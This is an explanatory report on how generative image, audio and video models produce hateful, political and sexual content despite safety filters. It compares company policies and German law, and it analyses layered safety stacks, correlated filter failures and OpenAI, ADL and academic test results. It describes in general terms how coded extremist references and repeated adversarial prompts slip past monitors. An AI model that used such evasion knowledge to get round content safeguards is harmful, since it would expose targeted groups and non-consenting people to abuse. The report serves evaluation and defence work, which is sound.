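# Hateful, politically contested and sexual content in AI-generated images, audio and video: how it gets past safety filters

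## What makes a generated image or recording hateful, political or sexual in a forbidden way?

Generative AI models make pictures, video, speech and music from a short written request, called a prompt. Many also accept an uploaded photograph or voice sample to work from. Each form of input or output, such as text, image, speech or video, is called a modality. The companies that run these models forbid some uses, and this report covers three kinds of forbidden content: hateful content, deceptive or campaigning political content, and sexual content, especially sexual pictures of real people who never agreed to them. To enforce their rules, the companies automatically check both the request and the result.

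Forbidden content still gets past safety filters, partly because it can be hard to tell what is forbidden. A model can combine harmless parts into a forbidden picture, and whether a picture breaks a rule often depends on purpose, consent or setting, which the picture may not show.

### How a request becomes an image or a voice

OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, like many other image generators, are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to real images in stages until only static remains, and teach a neural network to remove the noise a little at a time. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure static and removes some of the noise at each step, as Heise's *Image generator from GPT-4o* explains. A text model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which steers every step towards a picture that fits the words. Many video generators apply the same process to a whole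 sequence of frames.

In native image generation, a chat model makes the picture itself instead of passing the request to a separate image model. OpenAI brought this to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive, which means that it predicts each piece of its output from the request and the pieces it has already made, much as a chat model predicts the next word. Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. According to Heise, the final picture fills in line by line from top to bottom, while the newsletter Interconnects said it was more likely that a diffusion model finishes a rough first pass.

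The move to native image generation affects content rules. Previously, a chat model rewrote the user's request and passed the text to a separate image model. Interconnects noted that this gap made violations hard to identify and led to images of elephants when users had asked for none. A native generator works directly from the conversation and any uploaded photographs. OpenAI listed the new risks this creates: the model can alter photographs of real people, produce photorealistic images, and write legible text inside an image.

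A typical speech generator takes the words and a numerical summary of a voice, which it can derive from a recording. One network predicts the sequence of sounds, and another turns that sequence into an audio wave. Changing the voice summary makes the same sentence come out in a different person's voice.

All these systems can produce combinations that never occurred in their training data. A model that has learned avocados and chairs separately can draw an avocado-shaped chair, a stock example that *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) repeats. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a controlled test in which researchers listed every combination of simple visual properties, trained models on only a fraction of them, and then asked for the rest. The number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of images.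 The ability is uneven, since a text model that fails to separate two concepts can spoil the result. But *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that a large model has learned so many parts that much of what looks new to it may be a recombination of them.

This limits how much cleaning the training data can improve safety. A developer could delete every racist poster and still leave in the poster style, the uniforms, the cheering crowds and the faces. The same is true of voices. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary election. The voice company ElevenLabs banned the account behind it, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024), and the company's own detection tool rated a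 cleaned-up copy of the recording an 84% match with its technology. The call combined Biden's voice, which was available from many public speeches, with words that would have fooled nobody on their own.

### One symbol in four settings

A hate symbol is a sign that people use to express hatred of a group. Many such signs, including the swastika, also have innocent meanings. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, catalogues hate symbols in its *Hate on Display™ Hate Symbols Database* and warns readers to evaluate each one in the context where it appears.

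A user might request a 1930s-style recruiting poster with a swastika over a cheering crowd, where the symbol is used to encourage viewers to join in. The same poster could appear in a school history lesson, beside a paragraph on how Nazi propaganda worked, and a classifier that receives only the poster cannot tell the two uses apart. In an anti-racist cartoon of a boot coming down on a swastika, the artist needs the symbol to show what the cartoon opposes. The evidence of that purpose is in the image, but it depends on how the boot and the swastika relate, not on either object alone.

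The fourth setting has nothing to do with Nazism. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains used the swastika as a sacred sign long before the Nazi party existed, and they still do. The Standard's *Asian faiths try to save the swastika symbol corrupted by Hitler* reports that Japanese mapmakers have marked Buddhist temples with it since the 1880s, and also describes its place in Navajo healing rituals. The Nazi emblem usually stands tilted on a white disc, but shape alone doesn't settle the meaning, because religious swastikas face either way and neo-Nazi graffiti may not keep the tilt. People misread the sign too. A Jain doctor in Cleveland described hiding pictures that contained it when the children's friends came to visit. The ADL considers hatred the symbol's dominant meaning in the United States today, but cautions against assuming that meaning in historical, cultural or religious settings.

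OpenAI wrote this dependence on context into its rules for GPT-4o's images. Users could generate hate symbols in a critical, educational or otherwise neutral context, as long as the picture did not clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at the company, argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that a complete ban could erase meaningful conversations, and said the company would keep working on ways to identify harmful misuse. That position is reasonable, but it makes filtering much harder, because the filter must interpret whether a picture endorses a swastika as well as recognise that it contains one. The generator also has only the request to go on, and someone can request a neutral image for a lesson and later post it as propaganda.

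### Germany's law on Nazi symbols

National laws set different limits. Section 86a of the German criminal code makes it an offence to publicly use the symbols of unconstitutional organisations, including the swastika, the SS runes, the Hitler salute and slogans such as "Sieg Heil". The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, explains in *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025) that the law aims to make the symbols themselves taboo, whatever a person's purpose in showing them and even if that person doesn't approve of the organisation. In 2021 parliament extended the section to organisations on the European Union's terror list, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023).

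There are two exceptions. The law explicitly exempts civic education, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current events or history, and similar purposes, which covers the history lesson. The second exception comes from the courts. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the offence does not cover a depiction that obviously and unambiguously expresses opposition to the organisation. The case concerned merchandise for the punk scene that showed swastikas crossed out, crushed under boots or dropped into bins.

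A viewer must recognise the image's opposition to Nazism at first glance; probable opposition is not enough. In 2023, Bavaria's highest court found that a drawing combining the European Union's flag with a swastika failed this test. A year earlier, it had reached the same conclusion about a cartoon in which a soldier with Israeli attributes looked into a mirror and a soldier with a swastika armband looked back. The court reasoned that a picture composed for longer reflection cannot make its message clear immediately. Legal commentators conclude that irony and elaborate metaphor may count against an artist.

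OpenAI's 2025 rule permitted the symbol unless the picture clearly endorsed extremism. Where the education and art clause does not apply, German courts treat the symbol as criminal unless the picture clearly opposes it. An ambiguous cartoon is therefore allowed under OpenAI's rule but criminal under the German test, so a filter with one worldwide setting cannot follow both.

### The three content groups in company rules

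Companies' rules differ from one another almost as much as they differ from German law. The table compares the main bans in four policies: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026); Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024); SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which governs Grok, the chatbot of the former xAI; and the *Community Guidelines* of Midjourney, which specialises in image generation. All four also ban any sexual content involving children.

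| Company | Hateful content | Political content | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hate-based violence, terrorism, threats, harassment | Campaigning, lobbying, election interference | Sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content |
| Google | Hatred or hate speech, harassment | Misleading claims about government or democratic processes, made to deceive | Pornography, non-consensual intimate imagery |
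| SpaceXSI | No clause on hate speech; bans pro-terrorist activity | No clause on elections; bans deceptive impersonation | Undressing real people, pornographic likenesses |
| Midjourney | Images that people can view as racist, homophobic or derogatory to a community | Any image for a campaign or to influence an election | Nudity, sexualised imagery, fetishes |

Rules against hateful content centre on attacks on people for belonging to a group, but vary widely in what else they cover. Midjourney's policy covers anything that a community might find derogatory. SpaceXSI's policy has no such clause, though it forbids content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction, so a swastika could break its rules in Germany but not in the United States.

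The companies in the table forbid political deceit, campaigning or both, but none bans politics as a subject. Midjourney forbids even a true and polite campaign picture, while Google's clause applies only where someone means to deceive. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as creating or distributing messages at scale, in writing, sound or pictures, that argue for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign worker may use ChatGPT to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce robocalls or fake endorsements. OpenAI tried to block images of all public figures, including politicians, in its DALL·E models, then allowed adult ones in 2025, partly to make room for satire, with an opt-out for anyone who objects. Its current policy forbids using a person's likeness or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about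 what is authentic.

The sexual rules mix two tests, explicitness and consent, and a classifier can look for only the first in a picture. Midjourney and Google exclude pornography whoever appears in it. SpaceXSI's clauses on adults cover the likenesses of real people, and its policy has no general ban on erotic images of invented ones. OpenAI has been moving between these positions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in 2025 placed erotica among sensitive content that is acceptable in some contexts. Yet the GPT-4o image rules from the same spring aimed to prevent erotic imagery altogether. A planned adult option for ChatGPT still had no launch date in September 2026, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported.

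The same rules apply to audio. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) covers uploaded voice samples as well as finished recordings, and the company says it will judge possible violations by their purpose and circumstances. A single file can belong to several categories. For example, a fabricated sexual video of a candidate released the week before a vote is both sexual and political, and a slur in the caption would make it hateful too.

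### Four ways a request can go wrong

"The filter failed" can describe quite different events. In the simplest case, a user openly asks for a Nazi recruiting poster and gets one, because the checks missed it or nobody wrote a rule against it.

In filter evasion, a user who knows that a request breaks the rules works around the filters to get forbidden content from a generator or past a moderation system. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all prohibit this, and ElevenLabs treats even an unsuccessful attempt as a violation. OpenAI's policy also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so an outside researcher who measures its filters without permission breaches its terms.

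Models sometimes produce forbidden images that the user didn't ask for. Midjourney acknowledges that prompts occasionally produce unsuitable images unintentionally, and asks users to delete them. When the request is innocent, only a check of the finished picture can catch the problem. Such accidents can be hard to tell from evasion. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the security company Mindgard got violent and sexualised images out of ChatGPT without directly requesting them, and that OpenAI added safeguards.

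The remaining failure is over-refusal, in which the system blocks a legitimate request, such as a Hindu family's request for a festival decoration with a swastika. Over-refusal leaves no offensive picture for anyone to report.

Published scores seldom cover all four. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests with prompts designed to elicit forbidden images. One version of the model produced a safe picture for 77.0% of the prompts, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe image that a user would have seen. A "safe picture" may be a harmless substitute for what the prompt requested. OpenAI trained the slower "thinking" mode of its previous model to make such substitutions, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), and 6.7% of the images from that mode broke the rules before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. Because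 every prompt in these tests was meant to produce a violation, the figures don't measure how often the same safeguards turn away the teacher, the cartoonist or the family with the festival decoration.

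## How do the safety filters work?

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5 measure several checks working together. A product's safety stack is the full set of checks it applies between a user's request and the delivered output. OpenAI described the stack for Images 2.5 in a September 2026 system card, the document in which a company reports a new model's risks, safeguards and test results. The product has two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and the figures quoted above are for Sunburst. OpenAI released a successor, Images 2.6, that November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, so the September results may not hold for it.

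### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks for the recruiting poster from the earlier example, with its swastika and cheering crowd, and uploads a photo of the local town square to use as the background.

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data, which happens before the user types anything. OpenAI filters its data to reduce personal information, and uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful material, including explicit sexual content. A safety classifier is a model that labels a request or a file as allowed or not allowed. A model that has seen few explicit pictures will be worse at drawing them, so the other safeguards have less to catch. Data filtering does much less to prevent the poster, because the model can still assemble it from harmless parts.

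When a user sends a request, a large language model (the kind of model behind a chatbot) checks it against OpenAI's policy. If the request breaks the rules, the system refuses it before it reaches the image model. OpenAI calls this an upstream refusal. The chat model can also refuse by itself, and OpenAI (2025) treated that refusal as the first line of defence for GPT-4o's image generator.

In its April 2026 card for Images 2.0, OpenAI assigned the check that comes before image generation to safety classifiers. A conventional classifier scores the request for each kind of forbidden content and blocks it if a score passes a threshold. A language model can weigh the whole request, including any purpose the user mentions, so it may treat a poster for a history worksheet differently from a poster for a rally. But it can't confirm the purpose, and a propagandist can claim to be a teacher. It also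 can't inspect the picture, which doesn't exist yet.

A request that passes goes to the image system, where a different model checks it again. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model, or monitor, and trained it to reason about both content policy and the intent behind a prompt. It accepts pictures as well as text, so it can check the photograph of the town square. If it finds a violation in the text or the uploaded picture, it stops the process before the image model generates anything, which is called input blocking.

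The September card also lists a combined analysis of the prompt and the uploaded image, intended to catch malicious edits. Two harmless inputs can make a harmful picture. Separate checks would approve a photograph of a candidate at a desk and a request to add a pile of banknotes, but the result could pass for evidence of a bribe. Even a combined check can't tell whether the person in the photograph agreed to the edit.

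The image model then makes the picture, and it can also act as a safeguard. It might draw the crowd and the lettering but leave out the swastika, and OpenAI's test would count that image as safe.

Finally, in output blocking, the monitor checks the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the rules. Because only this check examines what the user would receive, it can catch a forbidden picture that an innocent request produced by accident, or one that came from wording the earlier checks didn't recognize. But it can't tell whether a poster is meant for a classroom or a rally.

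OpenAI also reviews activity after it delivers content, a practice it calls offline monitoring. Reviewing many requests from one account can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. The September card gives details only for biological risks, where automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse and OpenAI suspends some accounts. A prohibited image may already be in circulation by the time of the review, so offline monitoring does more to limit repeated misuse than to prevent the first case.

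### What happens to 10,000 adversarial prompts

OpenAI did not state how many rule-breaking prompts it used to test the whole stack, but the results quoted earlier are easier to picture on a scale of 10,000:

| Result for Sunburst | Share | Per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model made a safe image | 77.0% | 7,700 |
| The safeguards blocked the prompt or image | 21.9% | 2,190 |
| An unsafe image would have reached the user | 1.09% | 109 |

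The missing prompt is due to rounding. Most of the protection in this test came from the image model producing harmless images, and much less from blocking. Of the 2,299 prompts that didn't end in a safe image, 109 (about 4.7%) got through. That would be the filters' miss rate if every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a violation. If some would have produced harmless images, the true miss rate is higher.

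The results behind the average also vary widely by subject. The model made a safe picture for about nine in ten political prompts but only one in ten sexual prompts, for which blocking provided nearly all the protection. A test with a different mix of subjects would give a different overall result, even with the same model and filters.

OpenAI ran the same prompts on Images 2.0 for comparison, and 1.64% of them ended in an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The rates for Sunburst (1.09%) and Flare (1.41%) were lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that both new models made safe pictures more often, so the safeguards had less to block.

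None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use, as OpenAI warns. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the company's coding tool Codex and its interface for developers. Multiplying that by 1.09% gives about 44 million forbidden images a week, but that would be a fair estimate only if every request were as hostile as the test prompts. If one request in 10,000 were that hostile, about 4,400 forbidden images a week would get through. If one in 1,000 were, the number would be about 44,000. Both shares are invented for illustration, and without the real one nobody can work out from the test how much forbidden material people receive.

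The test could also overstate how well the filters stop a determined user, because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while a person can learn from each refusal and try something else. Even without learning, repeated attempts make success more likely. If each of 100 prompts had an independent 1.09% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about two in three. Real attempts aren't independent, and an account that keeps breaking the rules may be shut down before it reaches 100, so this calculation only shows why a low success rate per prompt is weak protection against someone who keeps trying.

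Changing the test can change a safety score as much as changing the model. In April, OpenAI reported that 0.9% of the images from Images 2.0's standard mode broke the rules and would have escaped its filters. In the September test, the figure was 1.64%. The two tests were different, so the increase does not show that Images 2.0 became less safe.

### Why layers fail together

It is tempting to work out the strength of a safety stack by multiplying. If the prompt check misses 10% of forbidden requests and the image check misses 10% of forbidden pictures, then it seems that only 1% should get past both. That calculation is correct only if the two checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. The general rule is:

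P(both miss) = P(prompt check misses) × P(image check misses, given that the prompt check missed)

The last term can be much larger than the image check's ordinary miss rate. Imagine 1,000 forbidden requests, of which 800 are blatant and 200 are subtle. Both checks catch every blatant request, and each misses half of the subtle ones, so each has a miss rate of 10%. But all the misses come from the same 200 requests, so about 50 get past both checks. That is 5% of the total, rather than the 1% you would get by multiplying the two miss rates. This can happen even if the checks don't influence each other, as long as the same kinds of request are hard for both to catch.

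OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 makes it possible to look for this effect in a real product, because OpenAI recorded what each check would have caught by itself. An automated grader first identified the images that broke the rules. OpenAI then measured the recall of the prompt check and the image check, meaning the share of those images that each one caught. In the table, misses are percentages of the rule-breaking images, and the estimate for independent failures multiplies the two miss rates.

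| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image check missed | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Prompt check missed | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Both would miss, if independent | about 20 | about 56 |
| Both actually missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Undetected, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

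In the standard mode, 27 forbidden images got past both the prompt check and the image check, about a third more than the 20 expected if the two checks missed images independently. The prompt check missed 23% of all forbidden images but 31% of those the image check missed. The effect is modest, and with so few images, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. In thinking mode, the gap nearly disappears. On this evidence, the two checks' failures are only weakly related. Using both is clearly worthwhile, because in the standard mode the prompt check caught 60 forbidden images that the image check missed.

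The effect is larger when the image model itself counts as a layer. Thinking mode, which is trained to make safe substitutions, produced forbidden images less than a third as often as the standard mode. If the filters had still missed 3.9% of the violations, only about 0.26% of thinking mode's images would have been both forbidden and undetected. But the filters missed a much larger share, so the actual figure was 0.84%, almost the same as in the standard mode, and users were hardly any safer.

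The most likely explanation is that the model and the filters are good at recognising the same blatant cases, so the violations that get past the model are the ones that are hard for the filters to detect. Another possibility is that thinking mode, which can search the web and elaborate on a short prompt, may add forbidden details that weren't in the user's prompt. That would help explain why the prompt check did so badly. OpenAI also ran the same prompts through thinking mode more than once to collect enough violations, so a few awkward prompts may account for many of the 464 violations.

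The safety layers can miss the same content because of how they are designed. In both versions, the same safety reasoning model checks the uploaded image and the finished picture. If it doesn't recognise an obscure hate symbol in the upload, it probably won't recognise it in the output either. All the layers also enforce the same policy, so better classifiers won't help if the policy doesn't mention a symbol.

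OpenAI's automated grader for Images 2.0 judged each image ten times and took the consensus. Repetition helps with random mistakes, but not with a symbol that the grader fails to recognise every time. If the filters miss the same symbol, the test counts the image as safe. OpenAI acknowledges in the September card that its automated labels may contain errors. The reported rates are therefore best read as covering only failures that another automated system could detect, and a person who knows the symbols might find more.

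### Frames and transcripts in Sora 2

Sora 2, which OpenAI released in September 2025, generates video with speech and other sounds, so its filters have more to check than images alone. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), safety models examine the prompt before generation, then the frames of the finished video, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. A multimodal reasoning monitor and classifiers for child sexual abuse material can then block the video.

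Breaking a video into frames and text lets OpenAI reuse tools that it built for pictures and writing, but each conversion loses information. A single frame of a raised arm could come from a friendly wave or a Hitler salute, and it may take the movement before and after to tell which. A transcript loses the speaker's voice, so a transcript of the fake Biden call in New Hampshire would show someone telling voters to stay at home but not that the speaker sounded like the president. The scene description, which a model writes, can supply some of what the frames lack if it includes the important detail. These checks also need a finished file, which doesn't exist in a live voice conversation because the listener hears speech as the model produces it.

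In addition to using classifiers, OpenAI restricted what people could make with Sora 2. At launch, Sora 2 did not accept existing videos as a starting point, would not generate public figures from a text prompt, and blocked other real people unless they had agreed to the use of their likeness through a feature called cameo. Checking an image cannot establish consent, but the cameo rule allows the product to record consent in advance and block videos of anyone who has not given it. The rule therefore also blocks harmless videos of people who never signed up.

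In Sora 2, OpenAI also applied stricter thresholds to the app's public feed than to video generation, so a user could receive a video that the app would not recommend to others. This reduces the audience for borderline material inside the app but has no effect on copies that users download and post elsewhere.

OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters differently from those in Images 2.5. Red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, supplied thousands of adversarial prompts. OpenAI ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which lacks the usual training to refuse, and graded the videos. It then measured how many unsafe videos the production filters blocked and how many harmless ones they let through. The results mostly reflect the filters, because the model itself was not screening out forbidden content.

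Sora 2's filters caught 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos, doing worst on violence and gore and best on self-harm. The self-harm filters also made the most false alarms, blocking 5.4% of harmless videos, compared with 0.9% for extremism and hate. Stricter thresholds usually cause more false alarms, although some subjects may also be harder to judge. The 4.9% of violent and gory videos that Sora 2's filters missed isn't directly comparable with the 1.09% figure for Images 2.5. The Sora figure counts only videos that were already unsafe, while the image figure also includes the many prompts that the image model turned into something harmless.

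### How Google's and xAI's filters compare

Google's image model Nano Banana Pro appears to depend heavily on altering risky prompts so that the images come out safer. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which evaluated seven models, calls this "implicit sanitization". In the same evaluation, Seedream 4.5, an image model from the Chinese company ByteDance, tended either to block a request or to let it through, and when its filters failed, the images were often highly toxic.

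Whether a system softens or blocks risky requests affects how bad its failures are, as well as how often they happen. If it softens every risky request, an image that gets past the output filter may already be milder than what the user wanted, but if it relies on blocking, one missed request can produce the full prohibited image. With softening, however, legitimate users may receive a picture that differs from their request without learning why, whereas a refusal makes the intervention obvious.

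On T2ISafety, a benchmark for the safety of image generators, 52% of results from Google's Nano Banana Pro were safe, compared with 40% for Seedream. OpenAI's rate of almost 99% for Images 2.5 comes from its own prompts and grader, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's filters are better than Google's. Outside testers inferred Google's method from the model's behaviour. That behaviour could come from a separate system that rewrites prompts, or from training the image model to avoid certain content, as OpenAI did with thinking mode.

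The evidence on xAI's Grok supports even less of a comparison. SpaceXSI's policy forbids users from undressing real people with Grok, but that doesn't establish whether the product checks the prompt, the uploaded photograph, the finished image or all of them. *A Safety Report* included Grok 4.1 Fast among its seven models, but it contrasts softening with blocking only for the image generators from Google and ByteDance. Outsiders can count how often Grok delivers a forbidden picture, but they can't tell from that count alone whether a filter made a mistake or there was no filter at that stage.

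## How often do generators produce hateful images and video, and why do tests disagree?

In autumn 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) asked four video generators for hateful videos. The best performer, OpenAI's Sora 2, refused 60% of the requests. OpenAI had just published its own test, in which Sora 2's filters stopped 96.82% of unsafe extremist and hateful videos. In newer tests of image generators, the share of hostile prompts that produced a hateful picture ranged from under 1% to over 99%, depending on the model and on who wrote the prompts. Much of the disagreement comes from what the testers asked for and how they counted the results.

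### Fifty prompts and four video tools

For ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, analysts tested 50 written prompts between 11 August and 6 October 2025. They started with Google's Veo 3, Hedra's Character-3 and OpenAI's original Sora, and added Sora 2 when it came out on 30 September. Some prompts openly used the phrases or symbols of known extremist groups, while others relied on coded references that extremists use to get past moderators. The subjects included Holocaust denial, antisemitic conspiracy theories, white supremacist slogans and mass shooters.

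| Tool | Prompts refused, out of 50 | Share refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| Veo 3 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| Hedra Character-3 | 2 | 4% | 1% to 13% |
| Sora 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

With only 50 prompts, the estimates are rough, as the last column shows. For Sora 2, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so a range of roughly two standard errors on either side runs from 46% to 74%. The table uses Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples and gives a slightly narrower range. Both methods treat the prompts as a random sample of similar requests, but ADL's analysts picked them by hand, so a different set of 50 could change the result by more than the interval suggests.

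Sora 2's lead over Veo 3 is too large to put down to chance, but the difference between Hedra and Sora 1 could be chance. Sora 2 also had an advantage, because ADL had shared several of the prompts with OpenAI after trying them on the original Sora earlier in the year. Sora 2 refused those prompts, which is good for users but doesn't show much about how it handles hateful requests that nobody has reported. ADL doesn't say how many of Sora 2's 30 refusals were for the shared prompts, but if it was five, excluding them would lower Sora 2's refusal rate to 25 out of 45, or 56%.

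ADL's press release *New AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic and Hateful Content* (2025) led with the finding that the tools produced such content "at least 40% of the time". That was the rate for Sora 2, the lowest of the four tools. Veo 3 made a video for 80% of the prompts, Hedra for 96% and Sora 1 for all of them. Across the four tools, 158 of 200 attempts (79%) produced a video.

Sora 2 refused to make a caricature based on the blood libel, the medieval lie that Jews use human blood in rituals, but the other three tools made one that mostly matched the request. All four made a video about the conspiracy theory that Jews control the weather, and all four put the name of an online network that glorifies violence on a cartoon character's shirt. Sora 2 also added spoken praise for the network, although the prompt hadn't asked for sound. Checking the prompt could not have caught this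 praise, since it appeared only in the finished video, and checking the transcript would have worked only if the filter could detect the network's name.

ADL accepted that engineers may not know obscure extremist names and recommended that companies hire people who do, but it said basic testing on antisemitic stereotypes should have caught the blood libel. That distinction is fair, because catching an obscure name requires new information, while a filter that misses a centuries-old caricature has probably never been tested on the subject. ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, treated both as failures. He said that platforms which fail to recognise conspiracy theories or coded hate speech become "unwitting partners in spreading hate", according to Ynetnews' *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*. Such material also circulates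 most on video platforms. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube carried 79.2% of the posts in the dataset for CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism*.

A tool can accept a prompt without producing a hateful video. One prompt relied on a spoken phrase associated with the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch. Sora 1 makes silent videos, so it could show the armed man in the prompt but not the words that tied the scene to the attacks. ADL correctly recorded that Sora 1 did not refuse, but counting every non-refusal in the table as a hateful video would overestimate how many there were.

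### How one filter could score both 60% and 97%

ADL divided the number of refusals by the number of requests. OpenAI's 96.82% is a recall figure, which counts only unsafe videos. A video that is distasteful but within the rules therefore counts as a missed refusal in ADL's test and is left out of OpenAI's figure.

It is possible to work out what recall ADL's result would imply. Suppose that all 30 prompts Sora 2 refused would have led to videos that broke OpenAI's rules, and let *u* be the number of rule-breaking videos among the 20 it delivered. Then:

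recall = 30 / (30 + *u*)

| Delivered videos that broke the rules (*u*) | Implied recall |
|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 97% |
| 5 of 20 | 86% |
| 10 of 20 | 75% |
| 20 of 20 | 60% |

If only one of the 20 videos broke the rules, recall would be 30 out of 31, or 96.8%, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. So both organisations could, in principle, be describing the same filter accurately.

It seems unlikely that 19 of the 20 videos were acceptable, though. Some may look harmless to anyone who doesn't recognise the reference, and an automated grader might well pass them. The weather-control video is harder to excuse, because ADL says the rules in force during the test prohibited content that promotes hate, and showing a Jewish man secretly running the weather is familiar antisemitic propaganda. If several of the 20 broke the rules, Sora 2's recall on ADL's prompts was well below 97%, and the remaining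 gap must come from the prompts.

OpenAI's test prompts were probably easier for its filters to catch than ADL's. OpenAI collected them through red teaming, and it also used what it learned from red teaming to adjust Sora 2's prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. It does not say whether it kept the test prompts separate from those it used for the adjustments. Filters generally do better on the kinds of examples used to adjust them. ADL's analysts specialise in extremist references, and most of their prompts were presumably new to the filters.

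The gap is more surprising given another difference between the tests. OpenAI reported how well the filters performed on finished videos. ADL's analysts used the product as any customer would, so the prompt check and the model's own refusals could also stop a request before a video was made. With these extra safeguards, Sora 2 should have done better in ADL's test than in OpenAI's.

### Zero failures out of how many?

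OpenAI's results for still images look even better. When OpenAI compared Images 2.5 with Images 2.0, it reported hate and extremism separately. The Images 2.5 figures below are for Sunburst.

| Subject and model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, Images 2.5 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Hate, Images 2.0 | 82.7% | 16.9% | 0.36% |
| Extremism, Images 2.5 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
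| Extremism, Images 2.0 | 76.9% | 20.5% | 2.56% |

OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts for each subject, but the smallest set that fits all the extremism percentages is 39 prompts. In a set that size, Images 2.0 would have made 30 safe images, with eight prompts blocked and one unsafe image shown. Images 2.5 would have made 33 safe images, with six prompts blocked and no unsafe images shown. The true set may be larger, since a multiple of 39 would also fit.

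If the set did contain 39 prompts, the drop from 2.56% to zero amounts to a single image. Nor does a clean result on so few prompts rule out a substantial failure rate. If 7% of such prompts really produced an unsafe image that reached the user, the chance of seeing none in 39 would be:

(1 − 0.07)³⁹ ≈ 0.06

By the usual statistical standard, zero failures on 39 extremist prompts is compatible with any true failure rate up to about 7%. A system that failed on one such prompt in 14 would still have no failures in a test of this size about 6% of the time.

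The hate result is more reliable. Its percentages fit a set of 555 prompts, with two unsafe images shown by each model, though the set size is again an inference. Two failures in 555 give a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.3%. If those numbers are right, Images 2.5 made safe pictures for 28 more of the hateful prompts than Images 2.0 did, but the number of unsafe pictures that would have reached a user didn't change.

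These figures also allow a rough comparison with Sora 2. Of the 68 hateful prompts that did not end in a safe picture from Images 2.5, two (2.9%) got through. Sora 2's filters missed 3.2% of unsafe extremist and hateful videos. The similarity is weak evidence that the filters perform equally well, because two failures in 68 are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 1% to 10%, and some of the blocked prompts might never have produced a forbidden picture.

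### The same image model on other people's prompts

Outside researchers have since tested GPT Image 2, the model behind Images 2.0, and their results are far higher than 0.36%. *AnimalFarm* (2026) covers hateful images of animals and other non-human characters with human traits. The researchers sent 14,250 queries to several generators. They got 13,124 images and judged 12,584 of them hateful, so 88.3% of the queries produced a hateful image.

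The test covered three ways of making a picture: from text alone, by editing an existing image, and over two rounds of conversation. GPT Image 2 delivered the fewest images in all three. The table compares it with ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its files.

| Model and task | Queries that gave an image | Hateful, of images | Hateful, of all queries |
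|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, text alone | 66.6% | 100.0% | 66.6% |
| GPT Image 2, editing | 74.7% | 91.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT Image 2, two rounds | 81.8% | 92.1% | 75.3% |
| Seedream 5.0, text alone | 98.7% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Seedream 5.0, editing | 96.7% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen-Image-2512, text alone | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

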